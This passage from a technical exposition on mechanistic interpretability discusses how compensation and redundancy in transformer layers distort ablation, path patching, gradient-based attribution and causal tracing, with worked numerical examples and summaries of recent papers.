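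In path patching, researchers replace a component's output only along chosen routes. Suppose we replace $A$'s output in the final sum but let $B$ read the original. $B$ writes nothing, and the logit falls from 2 to 0. If we instead keep $A$'s original output in the final sum but let $B$ read the replacement, $B$ adds 2 to $A$'s 2, and the logit rises from 2 to 4. Ordinary ablation left the logit unchanged because these two effects cancel. Path patching can reveal compensation that the total effect doesn't show, but researchers must choose which routes to test, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with depth.

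The cancellation is also an example of what Mueller calls non-transitivity. $B$'s output depends on $A$, and the logit can depend on $B$, yet removing $A$ leaves the logit unchanged. Even when each layer strongly affects the next, the first layer may not affect the answer.

Ablating sets of components is the most direct way to detect redundancy. A 32-layer model has only 496 pairs of layers, so testing every pair is realistic. But it has more than four billion sets of layers, and computing exact Shapley values requires testing all of them. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which adds one component at a time to the set.

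Comparing joint and individual ablations also requires accounting for the number of components removed. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) studied transformers on a sorting task and ablated components that gradients had ranked as important. Ablating them one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1% on average, and ablating them together lowered it by 43.8%. The paper describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but 14 is its ratio to the average loss for a single component. The joint loss should be compared with the sum of the individual losses. If there were five components, for instance, that sum would be 15.5%, and the joint loss would be 2.8 times as large.

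Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, starting from a damaged run and restoring one component at a time. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares the two directions on simple logical circuits. If components $A$ and $B$ are both active and the output needs only one of them, removing either one has no effect, but restoring either one to a run that lacks both brings the output back. If the output needs both, as when $A$ identifies Miles Davis and $B$ looks up his instrument, removing either one breaks the prediction, and restoring only one doesn't recover it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third kind of circuit, in which contributions add up, and proves that both directions can find these. Using both directions therefore finds many components that one alone would miss. Both still miss a backup that produced no output in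 the intact run, because there is nothing to remove or restore.

### Optimal ablation and compensation

Li and Janson's optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant $a^*$ that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_A(x, a)$ is its prediction with the output of component $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two. Replacing the output with random values chosen independently of the prompt does as much damage as those values would do on average as constants. An average cannot be lower than its smallest value, so no replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage than the best constant.

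Li and Janson used this method to test how well small circuits explain GPT-2 small's choice between names, ablating every connection outside each circuit. With 1,000 connections kept, the best circuit's error was 62% lower under optimal ablation than under mean ablation, and 88% lower than under resample ablation. So some circuits may look incomplete because the ablated components send misleading signals.

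Searching for the best constant $a$ does not correct for compensation, because later layers can still respond during the search. If some value of $a$ causes a backup to take over, the search will favour that value. In the two-layer example, $A$ and $B$ would both still score zero. Li and Janson define a component's importance by the best performance the model could achieve without it, so zero is correct by their definition, but it does not measure what the layer did in the intact run.

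### Newer attribution methods

Testing every component separately is slow in a large model, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) found that the error in these estimates comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds, and less from non-linearity at the component itself. The paper added a second-order term for that response where a check suggested the gradient estimate was unreliable. This consistently improved the estimates in models of up to nine billion parameters, though only for changes to a single token.

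A more accurate estimate of an ablation's effect can still be a poor measure of contribution, since a perfect estimate of the effect of removing $A$ would be zero.

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate joint effects instead. They found a form of compensation inside a single attention head. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If we suppress the first position's attention score, the softmax moves that position's weight to the second, and the output is still 1. The output changes only if we suppress both scores.

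Gradients have the same blind spot. Let $s_j$ be the weight on position $j$, $a_j$ the score behind it, and $g_j$ how fast a logit $z$ rises with that weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

If the logit equals the head's output, the gradient for the first position is 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0, although the position supplies half the output. Edin and colleagues therefore flatten the attention weights when calculating gradients. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the same expression gives 0.08, so the position no longer looks irrelevant.

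Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), also treats the normalisation factor as fixed and corrects for double counting where two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. The researchers tested it on a public benchmark for finding circuits, using four models of up to eight billion parameters. The main score compares how well circuits of various sizes perform relative to the full model, and it can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best of the other methods tested in every setting and 0.93 for the basic gradient method. On a second score, which measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, GIM did about as well as the method that scored 1.56.

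Most of the improvement comes from changes other than the correction for redundant attention. Edin and colleagues removed each change in turn in a related task, ranking the input words that mattered to an answer. On yes-or-no questions with Gemma-2 2B, the full method scored 0.59. The score fell to 0.53 without the flattened weights that correct for redundant attention, to 0.37 when the normalisation factor was unfrozen, and to 0.09 without the correction for double counting. In some other models, scores rose slightly without the flattened weights. Edin and colleagues also caution that the causal question determines whether the joint or the individual effect is appropriate, and that GIM assumes a change will affect all the interacting scores.

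The *Conditional Co-Ablation* method, CoAx, looks for backups by comparing the effect of removing a component before and after the main components $S$ are gone:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

Here $z$ denotes the model's logits, with the subscript listing what has been removed, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the average size of a change, giving more weight to tokens with higher probability under the intact model. In the two-layer example, removing $B$ has no effect while $A$ is present but causes a drop of 2 once $A$ is gone, so $B$ gets a high score. A layer that does nothing gets zero. The number of runs grows only linearly with the number of candidates.

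On GPT-2 small's name-choosing task, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67%. The 94% figure fell to 40% when the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the result depends on which heads are missing. But the test is somewhat circular, because earlier researchers had identified the backups by how their direct effects changed after the same ablation. Ranking heads by that change alone gave 97%.

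Evidence from other tasks is weaker. The researchers compared the scores with the damage caused by freezing individual heads, across four kinds of mechanism. The two rankings were positively correlated in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. To use CoAx, researchers must also specify which components to remove first, and these tests ranked heads, not layers.

Ahmad and colleagues note that previous studies of self-repair looked for compensators by applying the unembedding directly to components' outputs, a readout that becomes less reliable farther from the last layer. They argue that this is why every compensator found so far is in the late layers. Early and middle layers may also contain compensators, but finding them would require measuring their effects on later components.

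### When incomplete repair is harmless

Compensation doesn't necessarily prevent researchers from finding circuits. Rushing and Nanda point out that researchers usually only have to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, not estimate its exact effect. A few components tend to matter far more than the rest, and repair is usually incomplete. If a head contributes 1.0 logit and later components repair 70% of the loss, ablating the head still has an effect of 0.3 logits. If most irrelevant heads have effects below 0.02, the important head is still easy to find.

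McGrath and colleagues are also cautious about abandoning ablations. They had originally planned to automate them, and concluded that ablations would still give some useful signal because compensation is only partial. But they warn that ranking components by total effect does not fully reflect how the intact network works.

The argument fails where repair is complete or exceeds the loss, which Rushing and Nanda say can happen on narrow tasks or with particular tools. The smallest Pythia models did slightly better on average without their strongest name-copying heads. The argument also fails for borderline components if repair is uneven. Suppose one head contributes 0.5 and later components repair 80% of the loss when it is ablated, while another contributes 0.25 and none of its loss is repaired. The measured losses are then 0.1 and 0.25, so a cut-off of 0.2 would exclude the larger contributor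 and keep the smaller one.

Mueller argues that missing even a few components could bias our picture of what a model does, because some kinds of function may be more likely than others to have redundant copies. The omissions would then be systematic. How common such redundancy is remains uncertain. In 2024, Mueller wrote that no one had demonstrated groups of components in large language models that all act at once and make one another redundant, and that effects in neural networks more often add up. Edin and colleagues have since found redundant attention scores in every input they tested, but these are parts of one head's calculation, not whole layers.

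The reply is also weaker for layers than for heads. Removing any one of many middle layers does a similar, small amount of damage, so modest differences in compensation could change their ranking.

### Causal tracing and editing facts

The study of factual recall shows how difficult it is to move from a layer's measured effect to a claim about its function. Meng and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing to find where a model stores facts. Li and Janson describe the procedure with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", which the model should complete with "Paris":

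1. Run the intact model and record its internal outputs.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the words "The Eiffel Tower", with three times the standard deviation normally found in embeddings. This makes "Paris" less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one component's output from the intact run.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

If $p$ is the probability of "Paris", the share recovered is approximately

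$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{intact}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

Meng and colleagues found a strong effect from MLP sublayers in the middle of the model, at the last token of the subject. They took this as evidence that these MLPs help store facts, and edited MLP weights there to change the model's output.

Causal tracing restores components instead of removing them, so it can detect duplicated work that an ordinary ablation would miss. If two layers both write information about the Eiffel Tower and a later layer needs only one copy, restoring either can bring back "Paris". But tracing cannot detect a backup that contributes nothing in the intact run. In the two-layer example, restoring $A$'s output to a run with both layers removed recovers the full 2 logits, while restoring $B$'s recovers nothing, because $B$ added 0 in the intact run. A high score shows that a component's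 output can be *sufficient* to recover a fact, but not that the model normally depends on that output or that the component's weights store the fact.

The way researchers hide the subject also changes the result. Li and Janson repeated the tracing on GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with an optimised constant instead of adding noise. On prompts they had not used to find the constant, the intact model gave the correct answer an average probability of 30.6%. This fell to 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. They then restored groups of five neighbouring attention sublayers at the last position:

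| | Noise | Constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest share recovered by any group | 20.2% | 42.6% (layers 30–34) |
| Average for groups centred on layers 15–23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |

The highest shares correspond to increases of roughly 4 and 9 percentage points in the probability of the answer. With noise, many layers appeared to help a little. Meng and colleagues had restored groups of layers because single layers had very small effects. With the constant, a few layers stood out, and attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% alone. These figures concern attention, so they do not contradict the claim about middle MLPs, but they show that which layers appear important depends partly on the method used.

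Hase and colleagues (2023) found that tracing results barely predict which layer is best to edit when changing a fact, although the layer where tracing finds the strongest effect seems the natural choice. Mueller cites this finding and asks whether missed redundant causes could explain part of the mismatch.

Compensation is one possible explanation. Suppose $A$ normally writes "Paris", and $B$ writes "Paris" only if it is missing. If we edit $A$ to write "Rome" instead, $B$ may write "Paris" and restore the old answer. Editing a later layer could work better, even if that layer had no part in recalling the fact.

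The mismatch can also arise without any compensation. If a late layer normally adds nothing to either city's logit, we could still edit it to add 5 to the "Rome" logit whenever the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower. The edit would succeed because the layer can override the answer, even though it never stored "Paris". Tracing tests whether restoring an output brings back the old answer, while editing tests whether new weights can produce a different one. To check whether compensation caused a particular mismatch, researchers could record the later layers' contributions before and after an unsuccessful edit and see whether any of them add more to the old answer's logit afterward.
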